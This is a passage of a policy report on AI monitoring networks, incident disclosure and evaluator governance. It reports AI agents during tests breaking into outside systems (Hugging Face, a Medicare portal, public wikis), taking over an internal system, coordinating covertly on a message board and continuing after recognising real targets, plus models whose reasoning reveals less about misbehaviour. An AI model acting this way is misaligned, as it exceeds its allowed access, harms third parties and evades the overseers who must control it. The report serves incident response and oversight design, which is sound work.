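Hersman's main example of poor coordination began on 12 June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that a narrow jailbreak had prompted it, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. She argues that the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. A fusion centre could have given them the same evidence sooner, though they might still have disagreed about how serious the danger was.

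Meserole would prefer to improve existing channels, including those between companies and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. But Hersman argues, in effect, that the existing bodies lack the necessary legal authority and classified systems, and have too few staff with the right clearances.

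Both can be right about different kinds of information. Companies can exchange a suspicious internet address without a new centre, and waiting for one would only delay them. But they can't discuss classified intelligence about a weapons programme through the Forum unless someone provides the necessary clearances and equipment. Hersman's case is therefore strongest for biological and nuclear threats, where a network would handle few reports but might need classified information to understand them.

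The centre would also need companies to trust a government that had just forced one of them to withdraw its products. A company may hesitate to report a worrying case if the report could lead to restrictions or become public. Meserole asks for clear rules on when agencies might have to disclose information that companies volunteer. He also wants channels to focus on information that someone can act on. A centre that received all 10,000 flags from the earlier example would spend most of its time on innocent people.

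### Privacy and competition law

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology. A monitoring network could intrude further on users' privacy by joining records that they thought were separate.

Private matching partly answers this objection. In the example with independent errors, each company enters about 10,000 flagged accounts and sees only 100 of the other's. But about ten of those 100 belong to innocent people, and each company learns that its rival suspects them. A network could reduce this harm by deleting unconfirmed matches after a short time and preventing companies from using them for other purposes, such as advertising.

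Government involvement could do users more harm, because agencies can do more than close an account. Hersman says the centre would need strong protections for civil liberties. One option is to let companies share descriptions and indicators freely but require agencies to get a court order before reading a customer's conversations, unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

Sharing information raises competition law concerns because the companies involved are rivals. If they agree on which customers to refuse, they could use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor or an unwelcome critic. Their reports might also reveal how many customers they have or what their unreleased models can do. The concern is most serious with model copying because the suspected customer may be a competitor.

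Companies can reduce the risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately what to do about an account. The Forum says its procedures protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its members have shared information about threats under existing law, so the law doesn't prevent all cooperation. But the uncertainty over distillation suggests that companies will be cautious without official guidance. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on competition and export-control law. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has also called for making it easier for AI developers to share information about malicious users, according to Fortune (2025).

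### People flagged by mistake

If one company flags a user by mistake, the user is inconvenienced. If every large company acted on that flag, the user could lose access to most of the best AI models on the same day, without knowing which company had flagged them first.

Some innocent people are especially likely to be flagged. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* points out that most advanced biological knowledge has legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a weapon may ask some of the same questions. Similarly, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. A detector that reacted only to the text of a scam could flag up to three people trying to protect themselves for every scammer.

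A company that receives a shared flag should review the account and close it only if it finds evidence in its own records. Users should be able to appeal, and every company that received the flag should be told if an appeal succeeds. The company that raised the flag may sometimes have to delay telling the user, since early notice could warn a real attacker, much as banks are barred from telling customers about suspicious transaction reports. But an indefinite delay would leave innocent people unable to correct a mistake.

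These protections take time, and delay is dangerous in an emergency. A company that receives credible evidence of an imminent attack could suspend an account at once and review the decision within a day or two. A brief suspension would harm an innocent user much less than a permanent ban.

### Models that run privately

If companies become better at finding people who move between services, some of those people will probably start running open-weight models on their own computers, where none of these methods can detect them. Ansari cites research arguing that restrictions on access can move risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

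Monitoring is still useful because open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, so an attacker who wants the strongest model has to use a company's service or steal access to it. Anthropic found a criminal market in stolen keys and accounts, which suggests that many attackers still find hosted models worth the trouble. This evidence is one-sided, though, because a developer can't count the attackers who never used its service.

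Many people who use open-weight models run them on rented computing power or use a hosted version. The company providing either service could join the network and share indicators of misuse, even if it didn't develop the model. It would have a harder time detecting misuse than a developer that controls its own safeguards, because customers may have modified the model or may run it on rented machines whose contents the company has promised not to inspect.

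A monitoring network must look for signs of misuse outside the AI service when a model runs entirely in private. Victims of a cyberattack may find the malware, and banks may notice the payments. This evidence usually arrives only after some harm has been done.

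## How were the AI incidents of 2026 discovered and reported?

Evidence from victims can also reveal attacks by an AI developer's own agents. Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems. One victim detected the attack while it was happening. Others didn't know until the developer contacted them, which in at least two cases was about three months later.

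The table draws on the companies' own statements where possible. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three organisations that its models broke into. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The programmer Simon Willison summarises outside researchers' timeline of agents posting on wikis that anyone can edit.

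| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in old records | 24 July | 27 July; it had not reached one of them by 30 July | 88–117 days for the earliest |
| Public wikis (OpenAI) | From 11 May | A moderator, on 2 June | OpenAI had not said by early September | – | – |
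| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI, in old records | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, during the attack | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |

The range is there because Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest cases. TNW noted that OpenAI had not publicly said when it learned of the wiki activity. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems, but it doesn't give dates or say whose tests were involved.

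### Who noticed, and who had to search

Outsiders noticed the most conspicuous agents. On one dormant German wiki, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. A moderator had already removed their earlier posts as spam. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It published a warning on 16 July and told law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was.

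Nobody outside the companies noticed the quieter break-ins. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected them. Australia's government had missed the Medicare breach too, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why.

The developers found these cases by searching old records, and Hugging Face's discovery probably prompted both searches. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and says it did so because of that disclosure. OpenAI (2026) was reviewing its models' wider activity by 28 July and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI might have found the Hugging Face attack without help, since its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

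Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found six that had led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Spot checks are a poor way to find such rare incidents, so developers need software that can search every run.

The developer also needs to have kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain information for investigators, including logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted their test logs after 30 days, they would have lost their records of the Medicare breach and the April break-ins.

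The delays in the table are probably shorter than those of incidents in general, because the table leaves out the slowest cases, which nobody has found yet.

### Where the Medicare delay arose

News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and then took at least 29 days to tell the government.

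OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on the fifth day. Prime Minister Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay was justified, but his government was responsible for about a tenth of the total delay.

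The government could have shortened those nine days by giving developers a staffed contact point for AI incidents, instructed to alert the AI Safety Institute at once. A deadline for developers would not have avoided the nine days.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the attack when its staff saw signs that something was wrong.

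| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal system that agents had been using heavily | Staff found that agents had taken control of the system, took it offline, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
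| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not known about the message board or understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

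On 6 July, a day after investigating the failure, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw that agents had exploited. Companies have long-established ways to report a software flaw to the firm that can fix it, but there was no comparable way to tell other AI developers that agents had started coordinating during a test.

The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

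If Hugging Face had been able to send its technical evidence to every large developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server up to four days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI, because agents were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July.

### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved, but only between 7 and 13 July. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Fortune (2026) reported that their analysis focused on how the agents used the message board to work together.

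That week includes the attack, so it is a reasonable choice for studying the agents, but it is a poor one for studying OpenAI because all three early warnings came before 7 July and the alert that exposed the agents came after 13 July. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the tests continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents during training and testing.

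Unlike air accident investigators, METR and Redwood could not set the scope of their investigation without asking the company. Evaluators in that position should at least publish the dates and questions the company ruled out. For its own three cases, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and have some access to the models. In principle, METR could then check whether Anthropic had missed anything in the runs Anthropic examined.

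Future investigators may have fuller records but learn less from them. Anthropic read its models' written reasoning to judge whether they had realised that their targets were real. One older model recognised this and continued, while a newer one stopped. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Investigators might be able to tell from such a model's logs that it had attacked a real company, but not whether it knew the company was real.

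### When developers share a contractor

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, the evaluator whose hacking challenges were mentioned earlier in connection with Astra. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in July.

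Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, so a fault in one of its environments could affect several developers at once. Each developer would see only its own strange results, so only Irregular could identify the common cause. It could search every client's runs as soon as one client reported a problem, but its contracts determine whether it may warn the others. Developers should require a shared contractor to tell all its clients about a fault in its test environment, without naming the client that found it.

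Similar incidents may also be weaker evidence of a shared tendency in the models if they happened in the same test environment. If agents from three developers break into real systems during tests, and each developer built its own environment, the models probably have a tendency in common, but if all three used the same faulty environment, the fault may explain most of the behaviour. Anthropic makes a related argument that its own cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is plausible for the run that stopped, but less so for the older model, which continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the system was real.

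### A central office for reports of flaws

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a flaw-reporting system modelled on those used in software security. Outside researchers often don't report flaws in AI models because they fear legal action or don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often exists in other companies' models.

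Under one proposal, a standard report would include the AI system's identity, the time, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, how often it appears if it is intermittent, the policy it violates, and labels that help the recipient decide how urgent it is. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to everyone who could act on it, such as developers, hosting companies, app makers and government agencies, and publish it after a delay. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

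Such a centre could have helped most with the wikis. A report on 2 June would have reached developers 39 days before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI might still have connected it with the message board its own staff had seen. But the moderator had no obvious reason to think the spam came from an AI laboratory. The form would also have been hard to fill in, because it has fields for the system responsible and a way to reproduce the problem.

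Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July. A centre that accepted reports about unidentified agents could have passed Hugging Face's evidence to all the developers at once. It could not have helped with Medicare or the organisations in Anthropic's tests, because nobody outside had anything to report.

### What reporting laws would have changed

Legal duties to report usually begin when a company learns of an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

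Both laws cover only serious incidents. The EU's definition includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. California's mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified as one of those cases. The Medicare breach, which exposed no patient records as far as OpenAI could tell, probably would not have qualified under either law.

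Australia may set a lower threshold for reporting. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, the government said companies will have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the published recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government consider compulsory reporting.

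For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

A two-day deadline would have brought OpenAI's notice to Australia forward from 10 September to 14 August. That would still have been 56 days after the breach, because the deadline would not have helped OpenAI find it sooner. If OpenAI had also been required to search its records every month, and the search had worked, Australia would have heard within about 33 days. Anthropic took only three days to notify the organisations it could reach, so a deadline would have made almost no difference there, but a regular search could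 have saved months.

What developers must report also depends on how the duty is worded. Australia's recommendation mentions both "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents". If it covered only misaligned behaviour, Anthropic could argue that its models had misunderstood a badly configured test and that it therefore had nothing to report. The "agentic cyber incidents" category would cover the break-ins whatever their cause.

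Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. Combined with a duty to report, this could discourage companies from searching their records, because they might find evidence against themselves. AI developers could have some protection from penalties for incidents they find and report themselves, as pilots do. Companies that conceal an incident they found should lose that protection.

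### Sharing incidents and near misses

More than 120 technology organisations published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. According to Muncaster, the draft provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to anyone affected, and joint analysis meant to draw lessons rather than assign blame. SAFE would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and the people who operate it. It could then publish tests and detection rules for others to use, and no single company would control its findings.

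Krell, who doubted that six people could audit a frontier laboratory, thinks reports of near misses would be the most valuable. An agent that tries to get past a barrier and fails rarely makes the news, but other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt. He also points out that an agent's behaviour often involves no software flaw to fix, so existing systems for reporting flaws don't cover it.

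On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. As far as the staff on duty knew, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company. If OpenAI had shared this through SAFE on 6 July, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did to the public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic would have started its search 15 days sooner. OpenAI might also have begun its wider review earlier and found the Medicare breach.

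But a company can share only what its staff recognise as important. OpenAI's leaders did not understand why the agents' messages mattered in early July, so they might well have reported a software failure and left the messages out. SAFE would need to give its members specific examples of what to report, such as agents communicating in ways nobody intended.

OpenAI has also promised its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI planned to publish it within weeks, and that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. Both schemes let the developer decide whether an event is worth reporting.

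### Looking for traces in public

Outsiders can also search for signs of runaway agents without a developer's help. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation, and identified 12 kinds of trace. They give priority to three:

- conversations that users publish, in which a model deceives or disobeys them;
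- signs that an AI system is making unexpected connections or copying itself to other computers;
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already uses the first method and has documented hundreds of incidents. For the second, the most promising option in the paper is watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to keep sending it requests. According to the paper, much of the best evidence is private, and public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

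The paper appeared on 23 June, a week after the agents' activity on the German wiki surged. Its framework had not been tried on a real incident because, according to the paper, nobody had confirmed one. The wiki is now an obvious test case. The clearest sign of agents there was nonstop activity at a pace no person could keep up. The paper rates that sign as having low value because ordinary programs can easily produce it. The rating is fair, since the moderator took the activity for spam. The content of the edits revealed more, and researchers later used it to reconstruct what the agents had done.

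Monitoring cloud traffic would probably not have revealed any of the cases in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models in their own tests, so requests to those models would have looked normal. The method is better suited to an agent that has escaped its developer and has to get computing power elsewhere.

One of Anthropic's cases did leave a public trace. An agent published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's security system automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real computers had run it. Nobody connected the package with Anthropic until the company searched its own records. A network that collected reports of such removals could have asked developers whether their agents were responsible.

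Public incident databases would not have revealed the breaches any sooner. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, is based on a news article and dated 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed the breaches. Such databases can help researchers compare incidents later, but they rely on others to discover them.

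The Medicare breach left no known public trace. The evidence was in the Australian government's server logs and OpenAI's records, but neither the government nor OpenAI checked for almost eight weeks.

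## Who should run and pay for the network?

Nobody had the job of comparing OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach with the Australian government's. A network that does this job needs an organisation to run it and funding that the companies under scrutiny can't withdraw. The main candidates to run it are an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, a national institute such as UK AISI, an intergovernmental network, and a consortium of evaluators and developers.

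| | Industry body | National institute | Intergovernmental network | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None, beyond what members agree to | Vary by country; the government behind it can apply pressure | None over companies | None, unless governments require its approval |
| Access | Members' own models and user records | Mostly through voluntary agreements with companies | Whatever national institutes choose to pass on | Members' models, if developers join |
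| Expertise | Best knowledge of unreleased models | Strong where funding is good; can use secret intelligence | Uneven across members | Broad, because evaluators specialise |
| Independence | Weakest, since the companies run it | Independent of companies but not of its government | No single government controls it, but large members have more influence | Depends on who votes and who pays |
| Money | Companies | Taxpayers | Members' own budgets | Undecided |
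| Reach | Members only | One country, though it may host several developers | Ten members, without China | Worldwide in principle |

An industry body could start soonest, because its members already hold the models and the user records. But it would be judging the companies that fund it, and it could do nothing about a developer that refused to join.

A national institute has a government behind it, which can matter more than its formal powers. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that companies share unreleased models with the American and British governments largely because they are located in those countries and are easier to pressure. In late June 2026, the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold off on publicly releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access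 customer by customer, according to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Without one, a developer can't know what evidence would be enough, and outsiders can't check whether safety was the real reason for a delay.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares national AI safety institutes to the American agency that crash-tests and rates new cars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because a good rating sells cars. AI developers would probably have less incentive to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. Car buyers care about crash ratings because they may be in a crash themselves, but a business that buys a coding assistant gains little from evidence that the model won't help a stranger grow a pathogen.

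### The 2023 plan for a consortium

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that outside testing was developing badly. They listed six organisations that tested for large-scale risks in September 2023. In their view, only the think tank RAND had a strong record of objective research, and the others had strong ties to the developers they tested. One of the paper's 15 authors worked at Apollo Research, which was on the list.

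One worry is a race to the bottom among evaluators. If the law requires an accredited evaluator to approve each model before release, but developers can choose which one to hire, the least demanding evaluators will win the most business, because every approval is worth the same to the developer. An evaluator that finds few dangers then has less reason to invest in better tests, and so becomes less able to find any. Meanwhile, everyone gets used to clean reports, which makes it more awkward to deliver a bad one. An evaluator under this pressure may still report some risks, but mostly minor ones that won't delay the product.

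The paper also argued that evaluators were likely to divide their effort poorly among risks. Without coordination, half might study deception while none studied how AI could concentrate power. Evaluators also tend to choose risks on which they can make quick progress, because that earns recognition. Some repetition is useful in such a young science, because one team can check another's results, but accidental repetition wastes scarce experts' time.

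Under the proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would decide whether the model was at the frontier or resembled models that evaluators already understood, based mainly on the computing power involved. People would test a frontier model repeatedly during training to look for unexpected abilities. Other models would face equally strict tests, but evaluators could rely on established methods and might automate some of the work.

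The consortium would then assign the evaluators. It would certify them for particular risks, such as biology or cyber-offence, and limit the number of certificates for each risk. Every evaluator would write a report recommending approval or rejection. If one found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and developers, coordinate a response such as a pause in training, and update its standards. The consortium could not enforce any of this, so governments would have to require its members' approval before release.

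The consortium might also fix the price of each evaluation. Evaluators then couldn't undercut one another, and the consortium could pay more for work on neglected risks. The paper notes that competition law might prevent this, and that regulators might have to order the price-fixing or grant an exemption.

The proposal's best feature is that it would stop developers from choosing who tests them, as Anthropic and OpenAI still do. Limiting the number of certificates is more doubtful. The authors expect evaluators to compete for them by doing better work, but existing holders could also use the limit to keep newcomers out. They want experts with no stake in the outcome to award the certificates, so that the work doesn't go to evaluators with close ties to developers. They also suggest giving votes only to consortium members without a conflict of interest. Developers could join the consortium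 but would have no say in its standards.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several ways a consortium might fail. It could turn into a lobby for its members, or publish standards that nobody enforces. Some companies might join to learn from others and contribute nothing. International bodies can also survive for years without making progress, once the best staff leave or member governments start using them for political ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore consider starting smaller, with a few willing evaluators and at least one developer.

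A group with a membership similar to the consortium's already existed in 2024. CSIS describes an American consortium of more than 200 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, attached to the government's AI safety institute. But its members were there to help write guidance and develop testing methods. Joining such a group is much easier for a company than accepting an evaluator it didn't choose.

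### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of a statement that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they adopted the present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. UK AISI reports that the network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

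The new name fits because the network agrees on methods and tries them out in joint testing exercises. It can't make a company hand over a model or make a member adopt its guidance. The Seoul statement said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and developing evaluations together. When Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote in 2024, the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and they described it as more of a gathering than an organisation. The British government describes the coordinator's role as helping to shape rigorous measurement, which does not amount to inspecting developers.

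Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Ten institutes, some with weaker security than others, would have to protect the secrets, and companies might stop cooperating with any of them. Companies might also hesitate to let one institute test a model if it would pass the results to nine others. Adan and colleagues still thought institutes should share some results, so that those without access could learn about the risks. They suggested the network might eventually act as a clearinghouse, with secure channels like those between financial intelligence units.

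They also proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to everything the network shares. Countries just starting work on AI safety would be associate members, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers on particular projects. The tiers would let the network grow without giving every participant the same access to confidential information.

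The hardest question about membership is whether to include China. Some Chinese developers are close to the frontier, and a network without China can't examine their unreleased models or learn what they know about misuse. But the United States and some of its allies worry that China will misuse AI, and may not want to share testing methods that could help a rival build stronger models. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest making China an associate member or admitting particular institutions as observers. Candidates include the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and a think tank within China's industry ministry that evaluates models.

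Observer status for a fixed project seems the better first step, because if the cooperation failed, it would end with the project. A shared format for reporting incidents would be a good project, since neither side would have to reveal how it draws out a model's dangerous abilities. Members can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, so they would gain most from information that only the developers have.

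France has gathered a different group of countries around similar aims. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), November's Paris call commits its signatories to independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory in a standard form. Of the six countries that signed, only France and Canada are among the network's ten members, although the European Union represents Finland and the Netherlands there. Britain and Japan joined the discussion but did not sign.

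The French government's announcement set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The directory could still be useful if the signatories adopt the network's testing methods. If they write their own, evaluators will have two sets of results that are hard to compare.

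Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Britain could raise the idea of a joint project there without first settling whether China should join the network.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it?

Suppose five evaluators can each detect a certain dangerous ability 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

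| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| The network assigns one at random | 20% |
| The developer finds out which evaluators would pass the model, and hires one of them | 67% |
| The network assigns two, and either can raise the alarm | 4% |

The second figure is high because the developer needs only one of the five to miss the danger, and the chance that all five detect it is 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Developers can't usually find out in advance what an evaluator will conclude, so choosing has a smaller effect in practice. But a company that has worked with several evaluators will learn which are the most lenient. Assigning two evaluators costs more and produces more false alarms, but it protects against honest mistakes as well as biased choices.

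Payment matters for the same reason. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may lose a customer if it writes a harsh report. METR avoids this by taking no payment for its risk assessments, but somebody else has to cover the cost. Governments could pay, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that a government could threaten to cut funding over a decision it disliked. They point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a possible model. Its member states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large contributors have sometimes tried to get more influence, mostly without success.

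An AI network could separate money from votes in the same way by charging developers a levy, fixed several years ahead, and paying evaluators from the common fund. Each developer would then owe the same amount whether its evaluation was good or bad. The cost needn't be prohibitive. A draft federal bill would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum split that amount equally, each would pay about $17 million a year.

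A common fund would not protect an evaluator from losing access, so even METR needs to stay on good terms with developers. This pressure exists even if no developer makes a threat. If an evaluator has access to four companies and one withdraws after an unfavourable report, the evaluator loses a quarter of the companies it can compare and perhaps the work of several specialists, and other evaluators will notice.

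The network could weaken that threat by giving access to whoever holds the evaluator role instead of to a particular organisation. A developer could still remove an evaluator that leaked secrets, but it would have to give the network its reasons and accept a replacement chosen by the network. The public would learn of the change. Under the current voluntary agreements, a developer that stops inviting an evaluator back leaves a gap in the evidence.

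Staff who move between evaluators and developers create a subtler problem. Hashim's newsletter describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. American professors in those fields and in political science typically earn between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These academics weren't evaluators, but AI companies want evaluators' skills even more. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company next year may soften a report about it, even if the company pays them nothing.

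A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer, like the one Charnock and colleagues propose, would help, but it would make the work less attractive unless evaluators were better paid. The newsletter suggests that access to the most advanced systems may tempt experts even more than salary, because they can't study those systems from outside. If so, giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees would remove one of their reasons to leave.

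### What the audit rules of 2026 require

Illinois and the White House have both turned to outside audits, but these leave much of this problem unsolved. Under Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework, Transformer reports. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make modest ones. If a framework requires yearly tests of cyber-offence, an auditor can confirm that the company ran them on time, even though yearly tests are far too infrequent when capability doubles in less than five months.

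Two California bills deal more directly with who may check AI models. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and given some legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate. That protection would give developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency from 2027, and let people report auditors' misconduct. A similar register could help a network track evaluators' records across the companies that hire them.

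The White House Accord is voluntary and requires less. Its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company chooses its own auditor, the arrangement Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned about, but here no regulator has accredited the auditors. A signatory can meet the deadline by signing a contract, before anyone has examined a model.

The draft federal bill, known as the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois. CAISI would license auditing organisations, and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, as well as whether the company followed them. If the precautions fell short, the auditors would recommend changes. The draft didn't require companies to make them, although an aide to one of its sponsors told Transformer that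 the final bill would.

Licensing would give CAISI a way to act against lenient auditors, even if developers continued to choose their own auditors. But the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and both House Democrats and Republican leaders had doubts about it. At least one large developer, Google, has separately called for audits under government oversight.

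None of these measures, as described, would assign anyone to read the audits from all the companies, so a weakness shared by several of them might go unnoticed. A law could fix this at little expense by requiring auditors to send serious findings to one public body, even if the full reports stayed confidential.

### One central body or several?

Hugging Face's experience in July supports having a single point of contact. With several competing clearinghouses, it would have had to guess which one the right developer read. Common standards also work better when one body writes them, since evaluators can't easily compare results if each body defines a successful attack differently.

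In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) oppose consolidating AI governance. They compare it to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one link fails and no central authority runs the whole system. They argue that when several bodies try different approaches, everyone can learn which ones work better. They also expect close allies to cooperate more deeply than a worldwide organisation could, because a larger group has less in common. But they are writing about AI policy in general, including access to AI for poorer countries. Their argument applies well to testing, where variety helps, but is poorly suited to urgent warnings because everyone needs to know whom to call.

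A central body would also be an attractive target for thieves. Suppose there are six developers, and any organisation that holds their secrets has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year, independently of the others.

| Who holds the secrets | Chance of at least one theft a year | Developers exposed in an average year | Chance that all six are exposed in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, with all six developers' secrets | 2% | 0.12 | 2% |
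| Six bodies, each with one developer's | 11% | 0.12 | None to speak of |
| Six bodies, each with two developers', so every developer has two evaluators | 11% | 0.24 | Close to zero |
| Six bodies, each with all six developers' | 11% | 0.69 | 11% |

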